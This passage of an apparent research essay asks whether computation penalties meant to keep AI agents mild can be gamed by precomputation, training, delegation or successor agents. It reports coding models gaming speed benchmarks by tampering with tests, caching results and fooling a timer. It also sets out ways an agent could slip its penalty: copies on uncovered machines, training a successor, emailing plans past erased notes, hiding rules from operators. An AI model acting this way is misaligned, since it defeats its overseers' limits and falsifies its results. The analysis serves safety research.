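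Novelty therefore limits displacement, because storage can supply at most P/N bits per instance. Training still uses storage whenever that helps. With either 10 or 60 instances, a penalty of 0.5 leads training to replace three quarters of the lost run-time optimization with stored responses. With 200 instances, the same penalty changes nothing, because a model that searches is still worth more than stored responses spread across so many instances. A penalty high enough to reduce search in that case would also substantially reduce total optimization.

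Penalizing each bit is different from penalizing computation. If the model searches by drawing options at random, each extra bit doubles the number of draws, so 15 bits take about 33,000 draws and 30 bits take about a billion. A real effort penalty could therefore restrain long searches much more strongly than k does in this example.

### Assumptions and objections

Hubinger and colleagues present the formula as a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The most important is the assumption that each instance needs a completely distinct policy, so nothing learned for one instance helps with another. A commenter on the forum version of their argument, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, objected that language models such as GPT-2 handle many tasks with the same policy for predicting text. More tasks then make training more worthwhile, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

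This objection matters for displacement because a situation can be new without being new in the sense that N measures. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, for example, solved most of its puzzles from positions that were not in its training data. If every position counted as a separate instance, we would have expected it to fail. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, since an environment can keep the same broad features while its details vary randomly. The model is more useful if N counts only situations where stored solutions to other situations do not help, and there may be far fewer of these than an agent's varied experience suggests.

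The formula also assumes that f(x) does not depend on N, so that a good searcher is about equally hard to build for any environment. One commenter disagreed, arguing that practical search relies on domain knowledge and giving the example of logic problems that are hard in general but easy if they have a particular structure. One of the authors replied that environments probably differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to build an optimizer for them. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and neither offered data. If searchers are harder to build for more diverse environments, training is less likely to produce a searching model for a diverse environment than the formula suggests.

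Another commenter asked how many times gradient descent, the usual training method, halves the space of possible models. One answer was to take the share of all parameter settings that perform at least as well as the trained model and count how many halvings produce that share. This resembles the measure of selection in the test for displacement and has the same weakness, because the result depends on how one counts the options. Even with an agreed measure, the formula adds bits of training to bits of run-time search, which is valid only if a bit of each is worth the same.

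Another question in the discussion was whether some tasks need run-time search. Hubinger and colleagues pointed to chess and Go, where the best programs at the time used search. A commenter thought that a large enough collection of learned rules could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. The network of Ruoss and colleagues only partly supports this, because it plays chess very well without explicit search but is weaker than the engine it learned from.

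Someone else replied with a game in which learned rules seem useless. At each of ten turns, a player adds A or B to a string, and the computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version with no known pattern. The first player wins if the final string begins with a 1 in binary. From a fixed start, a table of 1,023 entries would cover every position, so even in this game the optimization can be moved into precomputation. In a one-player version with a random starting string, no table of practical size would help. A player who does not search wins half the time, while one who tries out sequences of moves before playing needs only two attempts on average to find a winning one.

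Few real tasks are so free of patterns. As a commenter on the post noted, search works in a new situation only if the agent can identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those would be. The hash game meets all three requirements because its rules are known. In an environment with unfamiliar rules, both run-time search and stored results could be less useful.

### Evidence from small transformers

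Experiments with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, show a similar shift between using stored solutions and solving each case as it comes. None of them includes an effort penalty, so they can help show how novelty affects the shift but not how a penalty does.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on problems in which a hidden list of eight numbers determined how inputs became outputs. The network had to infer this relationship from up to 16 noisy examples. When the training data contained no more than about 64 different lists, the network's predictions closely matched those of a method that is given these lists and weights them by how well they fit the examples. The network did well on lists from training and poorly on new ones. With more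 lists in the training data, its predictions approached those of ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the numbers from the examples alone and so works on new lists.

For the main network, the threshold for this change was between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Below the threshold, training on more examples brought the network closer to the method that relies on known lists, while above it, more examples brought the network closer to ridge regression. Larger networks had higher thresholds. The network did the same amount of computation per prediction above and below the threshold, so a per-decision effort penalty would be the same for a network that relies on stored solutions as for one that solves new cases.

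Storage can also fail gradually. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks trained on more than about 256 tasks memorized only some of them, and a linear extrapolation suggests they would memorize none beyond about 5,000. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds the shift away from memorization at much lower numbers of tasks in a simplified model. With 10 training tasks, the test error rose as training went on, but with 100 it fell steadily. These figures come from different tasks and networks, so they do not give a general limit on how many situations displacement can handle.

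The reason for the shift is also in dispute. In the toy model, stored solutions lose out because training must divide a fixed budget among more instances. Nguyen (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer and found that its memorizing and generalizing parts learn largely independently. Nguyen attributes the shift to which part learns faster rather than to limits on the network's capacity.

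Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain it in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts the training data and how complex the strategy is. Memorizing usually predicts that data better but becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. In three kinds of problem, they found that networks trained on a moderate number of tasks first learned the general method, then switched to memorizing with further training. The time this took grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

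The toy model does not predict this switch to memorizing. In the worked example, the best amount of run-time search is N(1 − k)/2, which does not depend on P, so extra training adds stored optimization without reducing the search. In the transformers, however, longer training replaced the general method with stored solutions. A developer with enough computation might therefore be able to store solutions even for a fairly diverse set of tasks, as long as the same tasks recur.

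## Who moves the work: the training process or the agent itself

In the experiments with small transformers, the training process stored the solutions without any choice by the networks. An agent that knows about its penalty could also choose to store results itself. These two methods require different conditions, so a designer who prevents one may not prevent the other.

### The training route

Suppose a designer trains a model on a reward that includes a penalty for each step of computation. Training gradually adjusts the weights towards whatever scores better. If one version of the model searches for 100 steps to find an action and another produces the same action in a single pass, training moves towards the quicker one. After enough repetitions, the weights hold answers that the model once had to work out. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model knowing about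 the penalty.

Hubinger and colleagues describe this as delegation. A base optimizer that selects a searching model has delegated part of the optimization to that model, and a time penalty favors moving that work back to the base optimizer "by pre-computing relevant heuristics". A penalty on the length of the model's description should have the opposite effect. In their example, a model has to find its way through one long maze. A general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn, so a length penalty could produce a model that searches even though it only ever sees one maze, whereas a time penalty favors the list.

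### The agent route

An agent that stores results for itself needs somewhere to keep them, such as a file or a second program it can start. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model which can save and recall information is under less pressure from a time limit, because it can spread a long computation over many outputs. In 2019 they described a network that keeps its state between episodes as completely hypothetical. Coding agents now do something similar with files. In a small trial in *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an agent worked on speeding up a program, then wrote a summary of what it had tried, what it had measured and which ideas remained. A new session started from the changed program and the summary. In all eight runs, the second session sped the program up further, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48, although some of the gain may come from the extra working time.

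The agent also has to predict which situations will come up and recognize that storing an answer now will save it effort later.

Finally, its score has to cover more than one decision. Take the table from the earlier example, which takes 10,000 steps to make and saves 99 steps at each decision. An agent that cares only about its current decision will not make the table, because nearly all of the savings come later. If the agent cares about all future decisions but gives each one 1 percent less weight than the one before, the savings add up to at most 99/0.01 = 9,900 steps, which is still too few. With a discount of 0.5 percent, they add up to 19,800, and the table is worth making. These figures assume that the penalty fully counts the work of making the table. If it doesn't count that work at all, an agent that cares even slightly about its next decision will make the table.

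Through the training route, a model with no memory and no concern for the future can end up with many answers stored in its weights, because the training process compares scores over all the decisions in its data. Erasing an agent's notes after every decision would therefore hinder the agent route but not the training route.

### Agents trained under a computation penalty

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that penalizes an agent's computation to make it milder and then checks whether the optimization has moved elsewhere. Such an experiment would need to give agents a goal with a known flaw, count how often they exploit the flaw, and compare agents that can store results with agents that can't. Existing studies can show that work moves, but not that this makes an agent less mild.

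Orenstein and colleagues built their Atari agents on DQN, a standard learning algorithm that normally makes 12 decisions a second. For each game, they set the penalty per decision to the average reward per time step that an ordinary DQN agent had earned. The penalized and ordinary agents both trained for 40 million decisions. The penalized agents ended up averaging 3.6 decisions a second and scored higher than DQN in 75 percent of 46 games. Results ranged from 487 percent better in one game to 30 percent worse in another.

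How the decision rate changed during training depended on the game. In Breakout, the agents halved their rate within the first million decisions, when they still played so badly that decisions were not worth the penalty, and raised it again as they improved. In Pong, the rate fell only once they were strong. Orenstein and colleagues also varied the penalty over a hundredfold range in shorter runs. In Pong, the agents played about equally well at every penalty, but in Breakout and another game, Asterix, high penalties lowered their scores.

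These agents never search. Each decision is one pass through a network, so their optimization was in the weights from the start. The penalty only made them run the network less often, which looks like displacement in Pong because they incurred smaller penalties and lost almost no score. Orenstein and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons for the higher scores: holding an action for longer may help an agent explore, and an agent that decides less often sees more of the game within the same training budget.

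Wang, in *Dynamic Thinker* (2025), penalized search directly. The agent chooses from nine items to maximize the total value it packs into a knapsack of limited capacity. Before choosing each item, it can search a tree of possible choices, and a trained network decides which branches to explore and when to stop. A perfect packing scores 1 before the penalty.

| Penalty per step | Steps per choice | Return after the penalty |
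|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.9 | 0.981 |
| 0.0005 | 4.5 | 0.960 |
| 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.933 |

At the highest of these penalties, the agent used 62 percent less computation than at the lowest, while its return was less than 5 percent lower, and part of that drop was the penalty itself. The network may have learned good packings that it previously had to search for, or the extra search may never have been of much use. Wang did not test which explanation was right, and left the computation used in training out of the comparison.

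Training does not always make up for lost search. In a version with a bonus for a perfect packing, a penalty of 0.008 cut the agent's search to 3.8 steps per choice, and it earned a return of 1.212. An agent that had to take nine steps every time earned 1.600 under the same penalty. Perhaps the penalized agent gave up searching before it had learned how much searching helped, much as the Breakout agents did at first. The Breakout agents later recovered, but this agent did not.

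*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) gives the clearest record of search turning into stored behavior. Its agents push boxes, navigate mazes and steer a robot arm. At each point, an agent can either take the move suggested by a reactive policy or call a planner that searches a chosen number of moves ahead. The reactive policy is a group of four networks that respond in a single pass. Every move takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit for each move of depth. Ten reactive moves therefore take 10 units, while making and carrying out a ten-move plan takes 15. The agent also receives a measure of the four networks' uncertainty, which indicates whether the situation is likely to be familiar to them.

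In most of their experiments, Labiosa and Hanna used a fixed reactive policy that they had trained to copy the planner on half of the tasks. An agent that learned when to plan did better than any fixed strategy in all five environments. In the box-pushing game, for example, it needed an average of 24.3 units, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed strategy. The agent planned less when the reactive policy had learned a larger share of the tasks, and it stopped planning when the policy had learned all of them. A higher penalty for planning also made the agent plan less, but training did not always replace the lost planning. In unfamiliar tasks, the agent sometimes accepted poor moves because they took less time than planning better ones.

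In a further experiment on three of the environments, Labiosa and Hanna kept training the reactive policy on the planner's moves while the agent was learning. Over about a million time steps, the agents came to rely entirely on the reactive policy, which Labiosa and Hanna describe as the optimal strategy. By the criterion for displacement, the planner's search had moved into the weights, and the finished agent no longer incurred the penalty for planning.

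Labiosa and Hanna built the copying into the training, so the penalty did not cause it and only gave the agents a reason to use the copy. The tasks also came from a small fixed set, so the agents could often reuse the stored moves. The agents' own plans supplied the training data, but the agents had no incentive to plan for that purpose, because their score covered one episode at a time and the better reactive policy mostly helped in later episodes. An agent with a longer horizon might call the planner just to train its successor.

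### Length penalties for reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every extra step costs their developers money. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes length penalties during reinforcement learning as a primary way to shorten these steps. Some versions penalize long answers less, so that hard problems still get enough reasoning. Another adjusts the size of the penalty during training based on the model's accuracy.

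If training moves the reasoning into the weights, a model should be able to write less without making more mistakes, and many do. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports reasoning 64.3 percent shorter on average and accuracy 5.7 percent higher than the original model's. Its method estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of the correct answer and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could drop 90 percent of its reasoning on easy school mathematics and still answer correctly. But accuracy collapsed once answers became too short for a model's ability.

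These results can be explained without displacement, because the missing steps may have been useless. *Re²* (2026) compared 128 answers to each problem in a set and found that longer answers were less likely to be right, even among answers to the same problem. Bad starts may explain part of this. Most of the wrong answers had gone wrong within the first fifth of their length, and a model that continues from a bad start is more likely to fail the longer it goes on. Training that discouraged long, failing attempts could therefore make answers shorter and more accurate without storing any solutions.

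One could test this by comparing the penalized model's answers with answers of similar length from the original model on the same problems. If both sets are equally accurate, the penalty has probably removed waste. If the penalized model's answers are more accurate, some of the reasoning has probably moved into its weights, especially if the advantage is large on familiar kinds of problem and small on new ones. Overall length and accuracy cannot distinguish these two cases.

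### Coding agents and the clock

The evidence that agents move the work themselves comes mainly from coding agents scored on how fast their programs run. The timing includes only the finished program's run, not the agent's work in writing it. A penalized agent that builds a successor is in a similar position, because work it does before the measurement starts doesn't count against it.

GSO, a benchmark of this kind, gives agents real software to speed up. An agent succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95 percent of a human expert's speedup. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes many attempts to game the score. GPT-5 examined each solution several times and decided by majority vote whether it was a real improvement. By this measure, an average of 30 percent of attempts were tricks, 18 percent were tricks that passed the correctness tests,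 and 1 to 5 percent were tricks that also met the speed requirement. The tricks include deleting features and tampering with the test software, and there is no separate figure for stored answers. GSO's makers also acknowledge that it can be surprisingly unclear what counts as a trick.

One GSO task was to speed up the exponential function in NumPy, a mathematics library for Python. A number stored in 16 bits can have only 65,536 values. GPT-5 wrote code that calculates the function for all of them on the first call with a 16-bit number and looks up the answers after that. The human expert made the calculation itself faster. GSO counts the table as gaming because it speeds up only one kind of call, which some of the tests happen to use. For those calls, it is an ordinary lookup table that covers every possible input.

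*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write faster versions of 250 programs for graphics processors, with speed as the reward. The model learned to save results from one batch of the evaluation and reuse them in later batches. It also found a way to make the timer report an 18-fold speedup when the program was no faster. Other gains were real. In one task, the original program multiplied two large matrices, one of which had nonzero entries only along its diagonal. The model found a better algorithm that skipped the multiplications by zero and ran 64 times as fast, without moving any work elsewhere.

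Both the training process and the model contributed to the saved results in this case. The model wrote programs that stored answers, but this did not require it to represent the timer or plan ahead. Training rewarded fast programs, some of which stored answers. A training process can therefore select for storing results even in a model that does not represent why this is rewarded.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark that Li and colleagues used, lists an even simpler trick. Some programs calculated nothing and passed because the checking software read the result from memory where the reference program had left the correct answer.

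Cui and colleagues found a case that involved more foresight. They tested seven combinations of a language model and agent software on 12 tasks and examined runs with implausibly large speedups. In one run, the agent studied how the checking software used its program, worked out what was special about the test, and rewrote the program to suit it. On another task, agents based on two different models found the same shortcut for producing the expected answers. Cui and colleagues inspected only some of the runs and don't report how often such behavior occurred.

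They also point out that engineers often tailor a program to its expected workload. They propose replacing the test data with equivalent data and checking whether the speedup remains, which in effect tests how widely the speedup applies. By this standard, a speedup that works only on the test inputs is a trick, though it might be sound engineering for a customer who never uses other inputs.

These cases show that coding agents move computation out of a timed period when this improves their score, without being told to. They are weaker evidence about effort penalties, because the clock timed the agents' programs and not the agents' own thinking. Also, most of the work they moved was plain calculation, such as computing the value of a function, rather than a search for the highest-scoring option.

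### The TPC-D benchmark

In the 1990s, database companies moved work out of a timed period openly and on a much larger scale. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body, says it approved a benchmark called TPC-D in April 1995. The benchmark timed 17 complex queries on databases of up to 3 terabytes. The queries were meant to resemble the more or less random questions that business users ask of a large database, and in the early years they took a lot of processing.

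By early 1999, several companies had released software that calculated totals and other summaries in advance and stored them in the database. When a query arrived, the software found the relevant summary without any change to the query's wording. Shanley (1999), in *TPC Benchmark Status March, 1999*, reported that this moved much of the work to the database loading phase, and that the times for several queries had fallen nearly to zero. The companies met all the conditions of the agent route because they could add stored results to the database, knew which queries were coming, and were scored on the whole set of queries.

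The council did not regard this as cheating, because the rules allowed it and every company could do the same. Its members agreed that the technology was valuable to customers who ran the same reports repeatedly. But the benchmark no longer measured how well a system handled unexpected questions. *The Making of TPC-DS* (Nambiar and Poess, 2006) says the council decided that TPC-D was "effectively broken".

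In April 1999 the Transaction Processing Performance Council replaced TPC-D with two benchmarks that used the same database. *TPC Benchmark Status May, 1999* (Shanley, 1999) explains the difference. TPC-R represented reports that a company knows in advance and allowed stored answers. TPC-H represented unexpected questions and banned structures that compute answers while the database is loading. TPC-R attracted little interest, and the council withdrew it in January 2006.

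The ban did not fully protect TPC-H. Engineers still knew its queries in advance and, according to Nambiar and Poess, could artificially raise their software's performance by tuning it to those queries. TPC-DS, the benchmark designed to follow TPC-H, had 99 queries with randomly varied details. It allowed elaborate stored structures for one part of the database and only basic ones for the rest.

Outside the benchmark, some queries were still slow despite the stored answers. Shanley reports that specialists at a council meeting said quick answers to familiar questions led people to ask new ones, for which the database might have no stored answer.

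## The argument that a measure blind to earlier computation can be gamed

A per-decision effort penalty has a gap like the one in TPC-D, which timed the queries but not the loading of the database. The argument that agents can game any measure with such a gap has four premises:

1. The measure counts only some of the computation behind an agent's actions.
2. Computation that the measure omits can produce actions that are just as good or better.
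3. The agent, or the process that trains it, can carry out that omitted computation.
4. Doing so scores higher than searching at decision time.

If all four are true, the policy with the highest score is one that displaces optimization.

To see why, suppose that an agent makes n decisions and that, for any policy it might follow, a table could hold the same actions and take l steps per lookup. The table gives the same utility as the policy it copies, and the penalty is λnl whichever policy that is. The best score available from a table is therefore

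max E[U] − λnl.

The second term is the same for every table, so the best table is the one an agent with no penalty would choose. Raising λ lowers every table's score equally, so it can't make a milder table preferable. At Kinniment's slot machine, a player with such a table would cash a perfect 1 regardless of the ticket price. Only a policy that uses less computation than a lookup, such as always taking the same action, could score higher.

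This result is about the highest-scoring policy, which an actual agent may never find. An ideal optimizer, which always finds that policy, will game every measure for which the premises hold. Concluding that a particular agent will game its measure also requires evidence about what that agent or its training would discover. Arbital predicted that researchers would have to study mild optimization mainly by analyzing idealized agents with unlimited computation, because the failures seemed hard to produce in the machine learning of the time. Such an analysis can support only the conclusion about ideal optimizers.

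The first premise is true of a per-decision effort penalty by definition. The other three need more support.

### Tables and advice

In its simplest form, the second premise is a mathematical fact. If an agent can meet only finitely many situations, a table can list the action that any given rule assigns to each one, however hard the rule is to compute. An agent with a limited lifetime and digital sensors can receive only finitely many inputs, so a complete table for it always exists in principle. Looking up an entry also takes little computation. A binary search of a billion sorted entries takes about 30 comparisons.

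But the table may be far too large to build. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, roughly three million billion times the number of positions in the seven-piece chess tables. If the right action depends on the last two pictures, the table needs 10⁶⁰ entries. So the observation about finite tables shows that a policy without search exists, but not that anyone could produce it.

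Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, calls help of this kind advice. An advice string is an extra input to a program that can depend on the length of the problem but not on the particular problem, so a single string has to serve every problem of that length. The theory does not count the work of finding the string. A complete table of answers is one possible advice string, but for yes-or-no questions about n binary digits it takes 2ⁿ bits. Theorists are usually more interested in what much shorter advice can do.

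Testing whether a number is prime shows how effective short advice can be. The Miller–Rabin test checks a number using a second number, called a base. A prime passes with every base. A number that isn't prime fails with most bases but passes with a few, so people normally try several bases at random. For numbers up to about 4.7 billion, however, the bases 2, 7 and 61 are enough, because only primes in that range pass with all three. Establishing this took a large computation, but it only had to be done once, and a program can now store these three numbers instead of a table with billions of entries.

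With advice, a program can even answer questions that no program can answer in general without it. Suppose we number all computer programs and let the advice for inputs of length n be a single bit, 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. The right bit exists for every n, but no method can find all of them. Results about free advice can therefore be true even when nobody could obtain the advice.

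Most rules can't be compressed into much shorter advice. A yes-or-no rule for n binary digits can be written as a table of 2ⁿ bits, and each possible table defines a different rule. There are far fewer strings at least ten bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one rule in 500 has a description that short. The second premise is plausible for practical agents only because good behavior usually follows patterns. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues could solve positions it had never seen because good chess moves have a lot in common.

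### Free precomputation in cryptography

The closest worked-out precedent is in cryptography. A system has a security level of 2¹²⁸ if an attacker needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to break it. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, point out that the standard formal definitions count the steps needed to run an attack but not the work needed to find it. Under these definitions, a system is secure only if no fast attack exists, but a fast attack can exist even if finding it would take an impossible amount of work.

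In 1994, the cryptographers Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway measured an attack only by its execution time. Under that measure, an attacker could break a cipher with a table that lists every possible key next to the output it produces. For AES, a widely used cipher, a table for 128-bit keys would have 2¹²⁸ entries, but a lookup would be fast. In a later version of their paper, they therefore added the length of the attack program, including any table inside it, to its running time. Bernstein and Lange show that this doesn't solve the problem, because a much smaller table can still replace most of the computation.

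One of their examples is P-256, an elliptic curve in a US government standard. The curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everyone knows a starting point P. A user chooses a secret number k, adds up k copies of P, and publishes the result, Q = kP. Recovering k from Q is called the discrete logarithm problem, and an attacker who can do it has the user's secret key.

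The usual attack walks through the points, adding one of about 20 fixed points at each step. The current position determines which one, so two walks that reach the same point follow the same path from then on. A walk ends when it reaches a point with a rare, easily recognized form, such as a coordinate ending in a long run of zeros. The attacker starts each walk from a known combination of P and Q and records where it ends. When two walks end at the same point, the attacker has two expressions for that point and can solve them for k. The attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of the number of points.

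With free precomputation, the attacker can do most of the walking before seeing Q:

1. Start 2ᵗ walks from known multiples of P, each about 2ᵗ steps long, and store where they end. Together they cover about 2²ᵗ points.
2. When Q arrives, start a new walk from a combination of P and Q.
3. If the new walk meets a stored one, it ends at a stored point, and the match reveals k. Otherwise, start again from another combination.

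Let ℓ be the number of points on the curve. A new walk of 2ᵗ steps has a good chance of meeting a stored one if 2ᵗ times 2²ᵗ is about ℓ, which makes 2ᵗ about the cube root of ℓ. The attacker does about ℓ^(2/3) steps in advance and about ℓ^(1/3) for each key. With 10¹² points, the usual attack takes about a million steps per key, while the attack with stored walks takes about 100 million steps once and then about 10,000 per key.

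Bernstein and Lange later reduced the average work per key to 1.77 times the cube root of the group order. For P-256, that is about 2⁸⁶ steps after about 2¹⁷⁰ steps of precomputation. The table has about as many entries as the attack has steps, so adding its length to the running time still leaves the total far below 2¹²⁸.

One might reply that the precomputation becomes negligible once the attacker spreads it over many keys. Bernstein and Lange call this a fallacy. They consider 2⁴⁰ keys, about a trillion, and find that the precomputation alone comes to 2¹³⁰ steps per key, more than attacking each key from scratch. Another known method stores the end points found while attacking one key and reuses them for the next. It speeds up the attack by the square root of the number of keys, or 2²⁰ in this case. The order of the methods therefore depends on what the measure counts:

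| Method for 2⁴⁰ keys | Steps per key, counting everything | Steps per key, omitting precomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack each key from scratch | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸ |
| Reuse results from earlier keys | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| Prepare a table in advance | 2¹³⁰ | 2⁸⁶ |

An agent can likewise cache answers as it goes or compute them in advance. Computing them in advance ranks worst of the three methods here under a measure that counts all computation, but best, by a factor of about four million, under one that omits precomputation.

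Even when precomputation isn't counted, it can reduce the work per key only so far. For attacks that work in any group of a given size, the number of stored entries times the square of the steps per key must be at least roughly the size of the group. To get down to 2⁴³ steps per key on P-256, an attacker would need about 2¹⁷⁰ stored entries.

Leaving out precomputation can also rank systems in the wrong order. Bernstein and Lange compare elliptic curves over two fields (number systems) of nearly the same size. A known attack breaks curves over the slightly smaller field in at most 2⁹¹ steps, instead of the expected 2¹⁰⁴ or so, so specialists consider the other field much safer. But the standard definition of security doesn't count precomputation, which can reduce both attacks to roughly 2⁷⁰ steps, so under that definition the curves look almost equally secure. Comparing agents by their effort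 at decision time could lead a designer to a similar mistake. An agent that takes ten steps with heavily trained weights would seem milder than one that takes a hundred steps with no training, even if the first agent's choices reflect far stronger selection.

### How Bernstein and Lange would repair the definitions

Bernstein and Lange recommend two changes, one of which is to measure an attack by the chip area it needs multiplied by its running time. Throughout the attack, a table takes up area that processors could have used. With a table of 2⁸⁶ entries and one walk of 2⁸⁶ steps, the product is about 2¹⁷². An attacker can reduce this to about 2¹²⁸ by running many walks at once, but that is no better than the usual attack without a table. In their examples, this measure removes nearly all the benefit of precomputation, except in some cipher attacks that have a very small chance of success.

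The other change is to count an attack only if a small program could produce it with limited computation. Without the size limit, the program could contain the finished attack and print it. Without the computation limit, a short program could produce the table for P-256 by running for 2¹⁷⁰ steps. Bernstein and Lange acknowledge an objection to the size limit: many people working together have already written gigabytes of software, so real attackers might be able to produce attacks that the limit excludes.

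They reject two alternatives. The first is to measure an attack by the number of logic gates it needs. A single lookup would then take many gates, but these attacks can do their lookups in large batches, which need fewer gates per lookup. The second is to require a single attack to work against a whole family of systems, so that a table for one curve would not help. But people use particular systems such as P-256 and want to know whether those are secure.

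Training an AI agent is like running the small program that prints an attack. The code is short compared with the weights it produces, and nearly all the effort goes into running it. A rule that limited only the length of the code would therefore restrain training very little.

P-256 is safe from this attack because nobody can do the precomputation. Bernstein and Lange estimate that a 65-megawatt data center could perform about 2⁸⁷ bit operations a year. At that rate, the precomputation's 2¹⁷⁰ steps would take more than 10²⁵ years. The strong conclusion is true because an ideal attacker would game the security definition, but the weak conclusion is false for every real attacker. For AI agents, the computation that the measure omits is often feasible, as was the engine analysis behind the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues.

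### Whether agents can reach the omitted computation

The third premise is hard to deny for training, because developers do a great deal of computation before an agent faces its first situation. The fourth premise is true of training if the training reward includes the penalty and storing answers is worth the errors it introduces. If the designers instead train a model without the penalty and add it only to the score that the finished agent uses when planning, training does not reward replacing search with stored answers. The weights still contain optimization that the penalty does not count, but the penalty did not cause it.

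Training may not find a way to store answers even when doing so would score higher. Wang's penalized knapsack agent learned to search too little and earned a lower return than an agent that always searched. Such cases count against the weak conclusion but not the strong one, because training failed to find the best policy.

Another objection to the idea that an agent will move the work by itself is that it may have no memory between decisions. But an agent that can act on the world can often store information there. If its operators erase its notes but let it send email, it could send a plan to someone who is likely to reply and quote it. According to Arbital, a satisficing agent would stay mild only if all of its thinking ran locally on fixed, known algorithms that never maximize, and if it could build nothing in its environment that computes more than a pocket calculator. The third premise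 would not hold for an agent under these conditions, but they would also rule out most of what coding agents do.

An agent that cares only about its current decision has little reason to prepare for later ones, especially if the penalty fully counts the preparation. But it can still delegate work to another machine within a single decision. Instead of comparing a thousand delivery routes itself, it can issue one command that starts a program to compare them and book the best. The command takes little thought and the benefit comes from the current decision, so being short-sighted doesn't prevent the agent from delegating.

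New situations limit what an agent can store, just as they limit training, but the agent can still delegate a search that starts when the situation arises. Operators can discourage both strategies. If they shut down any agent they catch writing large tables or starting unapproved programs, the agent's expected loss of utility might exceed the penalty it avoids, which would make the fourth premise false. This depends on how reliably they can detect such behavior, and a short list of useful rules is easier to hide than a training run for a successor.

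### Trusting a successor

A commenter on *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* asked why an agent would not build a copy of itself without the constraint on thinking. The agent wants its own thinking to be efficient, but this gives it no reason to want the same of its successors.

Making such a copy may be difficult. An exact copy is easy to produce, but it would have the same constraint and also stop searching early. To get a successor that searches harder, the agent has to change the copy without damaging its abilities or its goal. It would probably have to train the successor, and training might produce a system that pursues something else, which is the same problem its own designers faced. An agent that understands this risk has a reason not to delegate.

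The slot machine gives a rough idea of how much the agent must trust a successor before delegating to it. When tickets cost 0.005, the player cashes 0.95 on average and spends 0.05, for a net result of 0.9. Suppose she can build a successor for free, and the tickets it draws don't count against her score. With probability r it pursues another goal and earns her nothing; otherwise it earns her a perfect 1. Delegating is then worth 1 − r on average, so she should delegate whenever r is below 10 percent. For any ticket price c up to 0.5, she nets 1 − √(2c) without a successor, so she should delegate whenever r is below √(2c). At a price of 0.08, this is 40 percent. Raising the penalty to make the agent milder therefore also makes it willing to rely on less trustworthy successors.

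The result changes if a failed successor does harm. If the player would lose 10 from a failure instead of gaining nothing, she should delegate at the lower price only if r is below about 0.9 percent. The trust objection is strongest when the agent expects a bad successor to be destructive by the agent's own standards and can't test the successor first.

The argument is much weaker for stored results that have no goals, such as a table. An agent that calculated the table's entries itself can also check a sample of them. A stored plan is similar, as long as events follow the forecast. A network that copies an agent's moves in a narrow task can make mistakes, but it has less opportunity to pursue a different aim than a general successor would.

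The agent can also get around the penalty by using exact copies of itself, which it has more reason to trust. Suppose it starts 100 copies on machines that the penalty does not cover. Each copy has the same constraint, stops at the first ticket above 0.9 and reports its result. The original takes the best of the 100, which averages about 0.999. Each copy optimizes only as much as the designer intended, but the selection behind the final choice is about a hundred times as strong.

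The objection doesn't apply to the training route, because gradient descent has no goal that a successor could work against. It adjusts the weights towards higher scores without assessing whether the resulting model is trustworthy.

### Whether a flawed penalty can protect itself

Kinniment accepts that an agent could game a computation penalty by delegating. She uses the penalty as an example of a bad measure, and argues that even a bad measure might offer some protection against being gamed. At the first step, the agent has not yet delegated anything, so the penalty still applies in full. The agent has to search for options, and it stops when it finds one that is good enough. If many ordinary actions are good enough, it will probably find one of them before it finds a way to escape the penalty, even though escaping would score much higher.

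One objection to the weak conclusion is that an ideal optimizer would find a way around the penalty, but the penalty keeps the agent from searching like one. The penalty also protects against other flaws in the goal, since an agent that searches less is less likely to find them.

Kinniment points out that this protection wears out. If the chance of escaping is the same at every step, the probability that the agent eventually escapes approaches 1. She gives no figures, but the slot machine can supply some. Suppose that one strategy in 10,000 is an escape and that all escapes score above 0.9. A player who stops at 0.9 chooses from the top tenth, so her chance of choosing an escape is 0.1 percent per decision. The chance that she does so within 1,000 decisions is

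1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

To keep this below 1 percent, escapes would have to be as rare as one strategy in a million, or one in a billion for a million decisions.

A higher penalty reduces the risk only up to a point. At a ticket price of 0.08, the player cashes only tickets in the top 40 percent, and her chance of escaping within 1,000 decisions falls to about 22 percent. At a price of 0.5, she cashes the first ticket she draws, whatever its value. Her chance of escaping is then one in 10,000 per decision, or almost 10 percent over 1,000 decisions. No penalty can reduce the risk further unless it stops her from playing altogether.

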